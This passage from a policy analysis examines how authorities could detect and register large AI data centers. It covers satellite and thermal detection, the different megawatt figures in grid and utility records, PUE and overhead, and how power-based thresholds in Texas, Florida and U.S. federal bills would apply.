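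### Where detection starts to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this partly on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers in satellite images. They report that it found every sampled facility above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

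Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. The perfect score on large data centers also doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake another building for a data center. In a search of a million buildings, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 10,000 wrong leads.

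Koopmanschap and Barten then assess how unusual a data center's cooling equipment would look by comparing three sizes of facility with survey data on American commercial buildings.

| Load | H100-equivalents | Typical cooling equipment | How common similar equipment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones |
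| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space, have central chillers |
| 100 kW | 100 | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings, with 58% of all floor space, have packaged units |

A 10 MW facility fits into about 2,000 square meters, and an array of cooling towers would look out of place beside such a small building. At 1 MW, the chillers resemble those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100 kW, the facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive equipment outside. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures from better angles, but these don't help if the facility looks like an ordinary building or container from the outside.

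Not every AI data center uses cooling towers, which weakens the case for 10 MW. Abilene uses air-cooled chillers at more than ten times that load. A 10 MW site could use them too, but it would need about ten large chillers of roughly 1 MW each, which is still a lot for a 2,000-square-meter building.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis from open research. That analysis shows that a facility of that size can be detected, but not how small a detectable facility can be. Researchers might find smaller ones with more effort, and intelligence agencies may already be able to. The American thresholds of 20, 25 and 50 MW are all above 10 MW, so satellite images could help to enforce them, at least until legislators lowered them to keep up with more efficient chips.

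### What thermal sensors have measured

The heat from a 10 MW data center is diluted when a satellite pixel is much larger than the building. Spread over a building of 2,000 square meters, 10 MW is five times as intense as full sunlight, which delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter. Averaged over a pixel 100 meters wide, it equals full sunlight, and over a pixel 500 meters wide, it is only 4% of full sunlight. Most of the heat also leaves in moving air or water vapor instead of warming the surfaces that a satellite measures.

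Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how its researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers near Phoenix, ranging from a 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus. They found that the cooling equipment released air 8 to 14°C warmer than its surroundings. Downwind, the air averaged only 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer than upwind, and the researchers could detect the effect up to about 500 meters away. Sensors like these could help confirm that a suspected site was running, but they would be a slow way to search for one.

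The best-known satellite study, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), estimates a larger effect, with the land surface warming by 2°C on average after an AI data center starts operating. But most of this warming probably isn't from waste heat. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, Judge (2026) notes that the study used temperature data at 500-meter resolution and that most of its 8,472 data centers were smaller facilities, around 10 to 20 MW, built before the AI boom. Dark roofs and parking lots absorb sunlight, and Judge argues that construction alone could account for the whole increase.

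In an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, the Uruguayan news outlet Amenaza Roboto tried to separate the two effects at a data center in the city of Pando. The site has a maximum capacity of 12 MW, and one of its four server rooms was empty. The team used thermal images from the American Landsat satellites, which have a resolution of 100 meters that standard processing refines to 30. It compared the years before construction with the years after opening, and the site with two nearby warehouses that had no industrial cooling.

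After the data center opened, the site was 2.1°C warmer relative to its surroundings. About 0.2°C of this was a background trend, and most of the rest came from replacing vegetation with a building and pavement. The servers and their cooling accounted for 0.32°C. Temperatures around the warehouses fell steadily with distance, but around the data center they stayed almost level for the first 150 meters.

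The team puts the odds that the 0.32°C arose by chance at less than one in a billion. That figure accounts for random variation in the 32,861 readings, but not for the possibility that two warehouses were a poor comparison for a data center. The result is still good evidence that free satellite data can contain a trace of a 12 MW site operating. The method would be of little use for enforcement, though, because the team had to know where the site was and averaged about eight years of data from after it opened.

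Friedland (2025), a poster from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, presents a simpler test. In Landsat images from the first half of 2022, a data center in Atlanta is visibly warmer than its surroundings. The poster doesn't separate waste heat from solar heating of the roof, and it doesn't estimate the site's power.

Sharper thermal sensors may do better. SatVu (2025), a British company, released a thermal image of a large site in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters. The image is sharp enough to distinguish rooftop chillers from transformers, and SatVu says it clearly shows which parts of the site are active. If so, thermal images could show whether cooling equipment is in use, which ordinary images do not.

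*Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the image most likely dates from 2023, although SatVu promoted it as near-real-time. The company's first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December of that year, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. A second, HotSat-2, went into orbit in March 2026. SatVu supplies its thermal images as relative values, with zero for the coldest pixel, so an analyst can't directly read temperatures from them or directly compare images from different days.

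None of these studies estimates a data center's power draw in megawatts from its heat and then checks the estimate against meter readings, so thermal imaging has no published error range to compare with Epoch AI's factor of 1.4.

### Heat shows size, not purpose

A large data center can't avoid producing heat. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because computing hardware produces significant heat that is difficult to mask. But measurements so far give less reason to think the heat is easy to pick out, at least with public satellites. At Pando, sunlight on the new building and pavement mattered about five times as much as the servers did.

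Heat also doesn't reliably show what a site is for. The Rockdale site is a bitcoin mine, but its warm chillers would look no different from those at an AI data center. Ordinary satellite images have a similar limitation. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2024 argument by researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that the number and type of chips are hard to determine from satellite images, and it agrees that images can't show the chips directly. Concealment weakens all of these methods, and Koopmanschap and Barten say hidden facilities of roughly 10 to 100 MW therefore can't be ruled out.

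Some of this uncertainty is acceptable in a domestic register, because an official who finds a large unregistered site can ask the owner what it does. Images are most useful when they differ from the paperwork. If a 100 MW data center counts as only 30 MW in grid records because of netting, an estimate based on its cooling equipment would still be above a 50 MW trigger if it were too low by a factor of 1.4.

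## Requested, contracted and actual power

Cooling equipment shows how much power a data center's designers planned for, which is often more than the site uses. The figures in paper records are often higher than actual use too. One site can have at least five different megawatt figures at once, so a power trigger has to specify which one counts.

The table gives the five figures for a hypothetical data center in its second year.

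| Figure | What it counts | Hypothetical site |
|---|---|---|
| Requested capacity | The megawatts in the developer's applications | 150 MW at each of two utilities |
| Contracted capacity | The most power the utility has agreed to supply | 100 MW |
| Installed capacity | What all the equipment now in place would draw at its rated power | 80 MW |
| Peak draw | The highest power the meter has recorded over a short interval | 70 MW |
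| Average draw | The year's energy use divided by the hours in the year | 63 MW |

The developer applied to two utilities but will build only one site, and it requested more power than it contracted for. It contracted for 100 MW to leave room for growth. Only 80 MW of equipment is installed because the operator is still filling the last halls. Peak demand is below 80 MW because servers rarely all run at their rated power at once, and average demand is below the peak because demand varies.

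The figures don't always fall in this order. A site with its own turbines can draw more power than its grid contract allows. Some operators install more servers than their supply could run at full power, because they expect that the servers won't all peak at once.

Estimates of installed capacity based on electrical equipment can also be too high. Data centers often have two supply feeds, each able to carry the whole load if the other fails. A site with two such feeds rated at 100 MW each can normally use only 100 MW, not 200 MW.

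### How much of the Texas queue is real

Texas offers the best public evidence of how far requests can exceed construction. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that supplies about 90% of the electricity used in the state. According to Compute Law Blog's *Texas ERCOT market and large-load connections for AI data centers*, the queue of large loads waiting to connect grew from 63 gigawatts (GW) in December 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025 and 410 GW in March 2026.

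These numbers come from ERCOT. *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026), a paper for ERCOT's board, gives the 410 GW figure and reports 198 new requests in the first quarter of 2026. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* takes the two earlier figures from an ERCOT filing. By June the queue had grown to about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it data centers, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state senators by ERCOT's chief executive. As of May, the most power ERCOT's customers had ever drawn at once was 85.5 GW.

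Much of the growth came in March 2026, when the total rose by 172 GW, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a compilation of ERCOT's slides. In mid-March, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) still reported a slight fall because of cancellations. ERCOT had just proposed a new way of studying requests, and the state's Public Utility Commission had just proposed new financial terms for applicants. Many developers may have applied to secure a place before the rules changed, though the totals don't show their motives.

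Comparing earlier requests with the power later connected gives some idea of how many projects arrive on time. White & Case's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue* (2025) shows that, as of June 2025, developers had requested about 18 GW by 2025 and 156 GW by 2030. Compute Law Blog reports that ERCOT had energized 5.3 GW by November 2025, less than a third of the amount requested for that year. Some of the remaining projects were probably delayed rather than canceled.

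Cobler (2026), in *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*, reports that ERCOT considers its own demand forecasts wrong because so many data centers apply for power prematurely. ERCOT's response is Batch Zero, the first of a series of studies that will assess many large projects together instead of one at a time. Projects were eligible only if they already had a grid study and submitted a technical model of their load.

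This test excluded nearly three-fifths of the requested megawatts, according to Vegas's preliminary figures from late July. Of 688 projects totaling about 498 GW, 315 projects with 274 GW had no qualifying study, and another 47 with 20 GW had not supplied the model. The remaining 326 projects, with about 205 GW, were eligible. That total is only a rough guide to what will be built, because some excluded projects may qualify for a later batch and some eligible ones will never open. It is still more than twice ERCOT's record demand. ERCOT planned to check a sample of projects for evidence such as equipment orders, land agreements and contracts with the companies that would use the computers.

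In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the interconnection queue and paused new connections. Developers could lose access to the grid if they don't disclose their ownership, their finances, and their projects' effects on water and the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT initially expected the audit to cover 250 to 300 projects, mostly data centers, with about 200 GW of demand (ABC13, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). By September, it planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). The pause could also affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

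The audit is close to a one-time register of proposed sites, enforced through access to the grid. It also suggests that the overcount matters less to a register than to a grid planner. A planner who expects 474 GW of demand may build billions of dollars of unnecessary power lines. A register of every request in Texas would have about 700 entries, many for sites that nobody will build, and a small staff could keep it up to date.

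### What Texas Senate Bill 6 asks of applicants

Texas Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, aims to make speculative requests more expensive and easier to spot. It covers new or expanded connections at any site with a total load above 75 MW, a threshold the Public Utility Commission of Texas may lower. According to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, the commission's standards must require applicants to show that they control the land, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, post security for each megawatt, and disclose their backup generation and any "substantially similar" requests elsewhere.

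In March 2026, the commission proposed detailed rules that would require a developer to disclose a similar request if approval of that request would lead the developer to change, delay or withdraw the current one. If both of the hypothetical site's applications were in Texas, each utility would learn of the other 150 MW request, and nobody would need to plan for 300 MW. The proposal is weakened by letting the developer decide which of its requests are similar.

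Compute Law Blog explains the proposed payments:

- Before the detailed study, the developer would post $50,000 in security for each megawatt requested. For a request of 150 MW, this comes to $7.5 million.
- On signing the final agreement, it would pay a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 for each megawatt contracted, or $5 million for 100 MW.
- If it withdrew or missed a milestone by more than six months, it would lose 80% of the remaining security.
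- If it went ahead, it would get the security back in stages, with the last part due only after five years of operating at the contracted peak.

The last condition would have discouraged developers from contracting for more power than they needed, because an operator that signed for 100 MW and stayed at 70 MW would never recover all its money.

The commission adopted a softer rule on September 18, 2026. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped the nonrefundable fee and extended the deadlines for using the power. A utility doesn't have to report unused capacity to ERCOT until the customer is 24 months behind schedule, according to *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026). The utility then deducts any unpaid bills from the customer's security and returns the rest. Capacity in Texas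 can therefore remain contracted but unused for two years after the developer misses its schedule.

Batch Zero separately required security of $50,000 per megawatt. This probably deters developers who have no financing, but it is a small sum for a serious developer. A planned campus in Fort Meade, Florida, would cost $2.6 billion and need about 1.2 GW, or roughly $2.2 million per megawatt. That figure probably excludes most of the servers. Security at the Batch Zero rate would add just over 2% to it.

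### From the contract to the meter

A site may take years to use all the power in its contract. Developers have good reason to reserve capacity early, because getting more later can mean another long wait. A House version of Texas Senate Bill 6 requires a utility that accepts a qualifying payment to preserve the customer's contracted capacity.

The contracted figure may rise over time. ERCOT's batch study will assign each project a number of megawatts for every year from 2028 to 2032. The hypothetical site might have 40 MW in its first year, 70 MW in its second and 100 MW in its third. A trigger based on contracted capacity should use the highest number in the schedule, because the authority would lose most of the early warning if the trigger used the current year's number.

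A large campus reaches its planned power gradually. At the Stargate site in Abilene, for example, about 0.3 GW of the planned 1.2 GW was operating in April 2026, according to Compute Law Blog, which cites Epoch AI.

ERCOT separates permission to draw power from actual use when it reports on the queue. It measures use at operating sites by their "non-simultaneous" peak, the sum of each site's highest draw, whenever it occurred. This total is higher than what the sites have ever drawn at once, but each site's own peak is the figure needed for a trigger based on peak draw. By lli-radar's count, the total was 3,883 MW in March 2026, while ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW to energize.

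So operating sites had drawn less than half of what ERCOT had approved. The approved total includes sites that hadn't yet started, so this comparison doesn't show how much of its contract a typical running data center uses. The all-time peak of 3,883 MW is also lower than the 5.3 GW that Compute Law Blog describes as energized four months earlier. An all-time peak shouldn't fall, so the earlier figure probably measured something else, such as approved capacity.

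Utilities rarely publish the contracts or meter readings needed to compare contracted and actual power at each site. *Powering AI*, Abreu's review of state policies on data centers, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finding that data center operators generally don't tell utilities or grid operators what hardware they have or how heavily they use it.

Utility billing terms give indirect evidence of how much of their contracted power data centers expect to use. Florida Power & Light, the state's largest utility, bills its largest new customers for at least 70% of their contracted demand, even if they use less. The utility had proposed 90% but accepted 70% in a settlement with data center developers and other parties, according to Compute Law Blog's *Florida utility connection and power contracts for AI data centers*. The developers evidently thought there was a fair chance they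 would use less than 90% of what they contracted for. The hypothetical site, whose peak is exactly 70% of its contract, would pay no penalty for the 30 MW it left unused.

The last step, from peak to average draw, depends on the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. Abreu puts data centers' load factors between 0.5 and 0.9. If a site peaks at 85% of its rated capacity and has a load factor of 0.9, it uses 76.5% of that capacity on average. The hypothetical site peaks at 70 MW, so with the same load factor it averages 63 MW, or about 552,000 megawatt-hours a year. With a load factor of 0.5, it would average only 35 MW. An authority that knew only a site's annual energy use could therefore badly misjudge its peak.

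Abreu says that data centers typically run at around 80% utilization. This figure is for data centers in general, and AI training sites may differ. Training runs can last for days or weeks with fairly predictable power use, while demand from people using a finished model rises and falls during the day. A site devoted to training therefore probably has a higher load factor than one that mostly serves users. But its servers can still draw less than their rated power, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

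### Florida's 15-minute peak

Florida's SB 484, which took effect on July 1, 2026, covers customers of the state's regulated utilities whose anticipated monthly peak load is 50 MW or more. The peak is the highest average load over any 15 minutes at a single location.

A data center's load can change quickly, so its measured peak depends on the interval used for averaging. If a site draws 90 MW for five minutes and 60 MW for the next ten, its average for the 15 minutes is 70 MW, which is under a 75 MW limit. Averaging over an hour would hide even longer spikes. This hardly matters for a register, since a brief spike reveals little about how many computers a site has, but the rule needs to specify an interval so that everyone calculates the same peak.

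Because Florida counts the anticipated peak, a utility can classify a customer before the site opens. The law also forbids customers from splitting a load into several smaller connections to stay under 50 MW. If a register also used the anticipated peak, its rules would have to specify whose forecast counts and how many years ahead the forecast should extend. The period matters because an operator could truthfully forecast 70 MW for next year and 100 MW for the year after.

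Florida wrote the law mainly to stop large customers from passing their costs on to everyone else, but it also requires utilities to collect ownership information that would be useful in an AI register. A utility may not knowingly serve a large load customer that China, Russia or certain other governments own or control, so it has to ask who owns or controls each large site. The law presumes that anyone with at least 25% of a company's votes or profits controls it.

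The same state uses a different measure, IT load, for taxes. Data centers qualify for a sales tax exemption only if their IT load is at least 100 MW, and the state reviews their compliance every five years. An operator therefore has a reason to report a high number to the tax department and a low one to the utility. An authority that could see both numbers could check them against each other.

### Which definitions catch the 100 MW site

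Suppose a register applied at 75 MW, the threshold in Texas Senate Bill 6. Whether it included the hypothetical site in its second year would depend on the definition:

| What the rule counts | Figure | Must the site register? | When the duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested capacity | 150 MW | Yes | At the application |
| Contracted capacity | 100 MW | Yes | When the contract is signed |
| Anticipated peak at full size | 100 MW | Yes | When the operator or utility makes the forecast |
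| Anticipated peak for year two | 70 MW | No | When a later forecast reaches 75 MW |
| Installed capacity | 80 MW | Yes | When enough equipment is in place, in year one or two |
| Peak draw over 15 minutes | 70 MW | No | In year three, if the site keeps growing |
| Average draw | 63 MW | No | Later still, or never |

At Florida's threshold of 50 MW, the site would have to register under all of these definitions. The choice of definition matters only when some of a site's figures are above the threshold and others are below it. If sites generally peaked at 70% of their contracted power, a 75 MW threshold based on peak draw would exclude sites contracted for between 75 and 107 MW.

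Larger sites would eventually cross the threshold under any definition, but a rule based on metered power could still trigger registration late. The average request in ERCOT's queue in 2025 was for 725 MW. A site of that size would draw less than 75 MW until it was about a tenth full, and by then it could already be running tens of thousands of AI chips.

### Early warning against accuracy

A trigger based on contracted capacity gives an authority notice before the computers arrive, but it also includes sites that may never use all the power they have contracted. This overcount would be a serious flaw in a tax or a construction ban, which would burden companies for power they don't use, but it is a much smaller flaw in a register. An operator with a 100 MW contract and a current peak of 70 MW would only have to fill in a form, which could record both numbers.

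Peak draw is more accurate, but an operator can control it. Abreu describes a test in May 2025 at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, where software from Emerald AI managed the work of 256 Nvidia chips. The software cut power use by 25% for three hours by slowing or postponing less urgent jobs, without new hardware. An operator that wanted to stay off a register could use similar software to keep its peak at 74 MW.

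How much computing a site would have to give up to stay under the line depends on how far above it the site would otherwise peak. A site that peaked at 78 MW would need to trim its highest peaks by about 4%. A site that would have peaked at 90 MW with a load factor of 90% has an average draw of 81 MW, which is itself above the line, so it would have to limit its computers almost all the time. Few companies would leave that much expensive equipment underused just to avoid registering, though they might to avoid a burdensome duty attached to the same threshold. The sites most likely to stay just under the line are therefore those that would barely have exceeded it. Late registration is a bigger problem because it affects even the largest sites.

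A sensible rule would count whichever is higher, contracted capacity or peak draw from all sources. The hypothetical site would register when it signed its contract and report its peak every year. If the peak stayed below 75 MW for several years and the operator gave up its unused contracted capacity, the authority could remove the site from the register. An operator could still sign for 74 MW and ask for more later, but it would have to register when it signed the larger contract, before the utility supplied the extra power.

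The authority could still use requests as leads, but not as a measure of size. Sites with no grid connection would have to register by their declared load instead. ERCOT told Utility Dive that such sites generally fall outside its connection process but may have to register with the state's utility commission.

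## Cooling, overhead and non-AI computing in the total

A utility's meter measures all the power a data center takes from the grid, whether that power runs AI chips, email servers or chillers. To estimate how much goes to AI, an authority would have to subtract the power used for cooling, other overhead and non-AI computing.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) takes care of the overhead:

IT load = facility load ÷ PUE

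The hypothetical data center had a peak draw of 70 MW in its second year. At a PUE of 1.3, about 54 MW of that reached its IT equipment and the other 16 MW was overhead. If 80% of the IT load served AI, the AI load was 43 MW. The meter measures the 70 MW precisely, but the PUE and the AI share usually come from the operator.

It is easy to apply PUE to the wrong total. Abreu describes a facility "drawing 500 MW" at a PUE of 1.56 and puts its overhead at 280 MW, which is correct if the 500 MW is IT load. If it is the whole facility's load, the overhead is about 180 MW.

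PUE is also normally an annual average, while a power trigger usually concerns peak power. Cooling equipment uses the most power on hot days, so Epoch AI expects the ratio to be slightly higher at peak. If the hypothetical site's ratio rose to 1.4 at peak, its IT load would be 50 MW instead of 54 MW.

### Why overhead varies

Climate affects how much power cooling takes, because a site in a cool place can use outside air for much of the year. *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* (2026), a report by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and security databases, shows that Strasbourg had a third fewer cooling degree days than Toulouse, also in France, from 2020 to 2024. Cooling degree days add up how far each day's average temperature exceeds 18°C.

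PUE also depends on the type of cooling. Evaporating water generally takes less electricity than blowing air over coils, so an operator can often lower it by using more water. Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

Older sites tend to have a higher PUE. The survey analysis *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025) found that about two-thirds of North American and European data centers up to 10 years old had a PUE below 1.5, compared with only a third of data centers over 20 years old worldwide. According to eu-LISA, a site with a backup for every power and cooling component will also generally be less efficient than a similar site with fewer backups.

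A half-empty site is less efficient than a full one because some of its overhead doesn't shrink with the number of servers. Suppose a data center with a full IT load of 10 MW has 3 MW of overhead, of which 1 MW is constant and 2 MW is proportional to the IT load. Its PUE is 1.3 when full. At half load, the servers draw 5 MW but the overhead falls only to 2 MW, so the PUE is 7 ÷ 5, or 1.4. eu-LISA reports that sites designed for a PUE of 1.3 frequently reach only 1.4 in operation, partly because they open before they are full. A new AI campus may therefore have its worst PUE in its first years, when an authority knows least about it.

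Cooling also depends on who owns the servers. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 white paper funded by Amazon's cloud business, explains that a company with its own servers can design them and the cooling as one system, while a company that rents space to many tenants has to cool whatever equipment they bring.

### Recent PUE figures

The industry's average power usage effectiveness (PUE) has barely changed in seven years. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, put it at 1.52, based on 644 responses. That average gives a small server room the same weight as a large campus. Weighting sites by size lowers the average to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). Data centers in the EU also averaged 1.36 in 2024.

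Individual sites differ much more than these averages do. Dietrich and Donnellan found that 26% of data centers had a PUE above 1.7, and 23% of respondents to the 2026 survey worked at a site below 1.3. Size explains some of the spread: 67% of sites with a power demand above 20 MW had a PUE below 1.5, compared with 37% of those under 1 MW.

The largest cloud companies report much lower averages. For 2025, Google reports 1.09 across its data centers and Amazon reports 1.14. Microsoft reports 1.17 for the year to June 2025, with regional averages from 1.16 in the Americas to 1.28 in Asia Pacific. The companies calculate these figures themselves, and the figures cover ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

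Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centers with a combined IT capacity of 15.1 gigawatts and a facility capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.3. This is weak evidence of how efficient AI sites are, because Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 or 1.4 for any site where it lacks better information.

The table shows how much IT load a site could have before reaching a trigger based on facility load. This assumes the annual PUE also holds at the peak.

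| Type of site | PUE | IT load at a 50 MW trigger | IT load at a 75 MW trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google average | 1.09 | 46 MW | 69 MW |
| Amazon average | 1.14 | 44 MW | 66 MW |
| Microsoft average | 1.17 | 43 MW | 64 MW |
| AI sites in Epoch AI's data | 1.3 | 38 MW | 58 MW |
| Industry average, weighted by size | 1.36 | 37 MW | 55 MW |
| Industry average, unweighted | 1.52 | 33 MW | 49 MW |

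Suppose two companies each install 45 MW of identical servers. The first site has a PUE of 1.09, so it draws 49 MW and stays below a 50 MW trigger. The second has a PUE of 1.52, so it draws 68 MW and has to register. Treating the sites differently makes sense for a rule about the grid, which has to supply the extra 19 MW, but it is backward for AI oversight because the companies with the most computing tend to run the most efficient sites.

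The distortion is modest, though. At a 50 MW trigger, it affects only sites with roughly 33 to 46 MW of IT load, and a lower trigger would include the efficient sites in that range.

European and British registers based on IT power avoid the distortion, but they require a measurement from inside the building and depend on what the operator counts as overhead. Google said on an older page about its energy use that its best site could claim a PUE below 1.06 under a common but looser interpretation of the standard. Counting every source of overhead, it reported 1.10 across its large data centers.

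An operator just above an IT-load trigger would want to report a high PUE to make its IT load look smaller. But companies usually want to advertise a low PUE, so an authority could compare the operator's registration with its sustainability report.

Even IT load includes much more than AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia GB200 server needs 1.53 watts in total for every watt its AI accelerators use at peak. Network switches and other IT equipment raise this to 1.74 watts, and cooling and electrical losses raise it to 2.44 watts at a peak PUE of 1.4. If the hypothetical site used these servers, only about 25 MW of its 43 MW AI load would reach the accelerators.

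### How much data center power goes to AI

Most data center electricity still goes to uses other than AI servers. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates worldwide use in terawatt-hours (TWh), or millions of megawatt-hours. The two bottom rows are calculated from its figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-optimized servers | 95 TWh | 175 TWh | 258 TWh |
| Conventional servers | 193 TWh | 195 TWh | 200 TWh |
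| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 TWh | 195 TWh | 243 TWh |
| Total | 447 TWh | 565 TWh | 702 TWh |
| AI servers' share of the total | 21% | 31% | 37% |
| AI servers' share of all server power | 33% | 47% | 56% |

The last two rows differ in whether they count cooling for AI servers as part of AI's share. Gartner's headline figure for 2026 is 31%, which counts all cooling as non-AI. Assigning cooling to AI servers in proportion to their power use raises AI's share to 47%. A rule based on whether a site is "mostly AI" could therefore give different results depending on how it counts cooling.

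Other estimates of AI's share of data center power in the United States differ widely. TechRadar reports Gartner's figure as 36%, while the electricity research institute EPRI estimates 15–25%. EPRI counts AI workloads and Gartner counts AI-optimized servers, which can also do other work or sit idle, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Because estimates of the national share can differ by more than a factor of two, an official shouldn't use it to estimate the AI load of a particular site.

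A new 200 MW data center is more likely to run AI than a 15 MW one. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), traditional data centers use 10 to 25 MW, while the largest AI centers can exceed 100 MW. However, large cloud campuses also store files, stream video and run business software, and some cryptocurrency mines are as big as AI campuses.

Bitcoin mines need special attention because they can change purpose without changing size. Most of their chips can do little except mine, so a mine can't switch to AI quickly, but its existing power supply is valuable to AI companies. In June 2024, for example, the mining company Core Scientific agreed to convert about 200 MW of its infrastructure to host AI chips for the cloud company CoreWeave.

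Converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI computing can leave its contracted capacity unchanged, so it may not require a new interconnection request. The customer, address and number of megawatts in the utility's records would then stay the same. Satellite images might show new cooling equipment, but otherwise an authority would depend on the operator to report the change. This is a good reason for a register to include mines from the start. The authority could begin with the EIA's list of 137 mines.

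### What load patterns can show

Training might be distinguishable from other uses by how its power draw changes over time. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results, so their power draw can drop and recover quickly. The IEA reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that server load in AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. Conventional data centers run many unrelated jobs, whose fluctuations in power draw largely cancel out.

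Over hours and days, however, training draws steadier power than inference (running finished models for users). A training site can therefore look erratic on a one-second chart and steady on a daily one.

Utility billing data would not show the fast swings. A site that alternated every second between 40 MW and 70 MW would look the same as a bitcoin mine running at a steady 55 MW on a meter that averages over 15 minutes. The authority would need fast measurements to tell them apart, like those from the phasor measurement units that FERC asked PJM to consider.

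Even fast measurements at the grid connection may not reveal training, because operators have reasons to smooth swings in power use. SPP limits its largest new customers to changes of 20 MW per minute. If a training run used all of the hypothetical site's 43 MW AI load, a 50% swing would exceed that limit within a second. Operators increasingly use batteries to absorb such swings, and the IEA estimates that data centers could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. A battery between the servers and the grid would also remove much of the evidence of training from measurements at the grid connection.

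Average use of capacity is also a poor test of whether a data center is used for AI. Epoch AI says that AI data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. Abreu's figure for data centers in general is about 80%, so a site averaging 75% could easily be an AI data center or another kind.

Training and inference also overlap. Developers now often train models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good answers. Producing those attempts is inference, even though it is part of training. A site may also run several jobs at once, and its meter shows only their combined power draw.

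Power measurements are more useful close to the chips, where batteries and other customers' jobs don't hide the pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten list power and network measurements, workload classification, cameras and inspectors as ways to check chips, but only at facilities already being monitored. A sudden change in a site's load pattern could justify a question from the register's staff to the operator, but it would be poor grounds for deciding that an unregistered site trains AI.

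### Rules that apply only to AI sites

Some rules combine a megawatt threshold with a test of the site's purpose. In July 2025, Executive Order 14318 told federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. Its definition covers facilities that need more than 100 MW of new load dedicated to AI work, such as training and inference.

Whether a data center meets a threshold for AI load can depend on whether cooling and other overhead count. For example, suppose a planned data center has a facility load of 130 MW, a PUE of 1.3 and 80% of its IT load serving AI. Its AI servers would use 80 MW, which is below the threshold. Including their share of the overhead would bring the AI load to 104 MW, which is above it.

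The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), the companion to Barragán and Beyer's House bill, applies its threshold to the whole site. It covers a facility, or a group of connected facilities, with a rated capacity or peak load above 50 MW that houses and operates infrastructure "for the purpose of" AI training, inference or deployment at scale. It sets no minimum share for AI. A 60 MW data center with one small AI cluster would arguably have to report, unless the phrase "at scale", which the bill doesn't define, excludes it.

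Under the bill, operators would report their site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) and its power from the grid, on-site generation and backup systems, which would let an official calculate the IT load. A 2024 version made reporting voluntary and had no power threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Another bill in the U.S. Congress defines a data center as a facility that has a peak demand above 50 MW and "primarily contains" equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. The definition doesn't mention AI, so it would include bitcoin mines and ordinary cloud sites, but an inspector could apply it by walking through the building.

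Small differences in wording can decide whether the hypothetical site has to register. With a 50 MW threshold, the results would be:

| What the rule counts | Hypothetical site | Must it register? |
|---|---|---|
| Facility load, if the site runs any AI | 70 MW | Yes |
| IT load | 54 MW | Yes |
| IT load serving AI | 43 MW | No |
| IT load serving AI, plus its share of overhead | 56 MW | Yes |

If the ratio at peak is between 1.2 and 1.4 and the AI share is between 60% and 90%, the IT load serving AI could be anywhere from 30 to 53 MW. Even with a perfect meter reading, an authority couldn't confidently say which side of the threshold the site was on.

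### Who checks the purpose

Under the Senate bill, the Environmental Protection Agency must require enough detail to verify that each report is accurate and complete. But an operator that decided its site wasn't an AI data center wouldn't file a report, and the bill doesn't assign anyone to look for such sites or check what their computers do.

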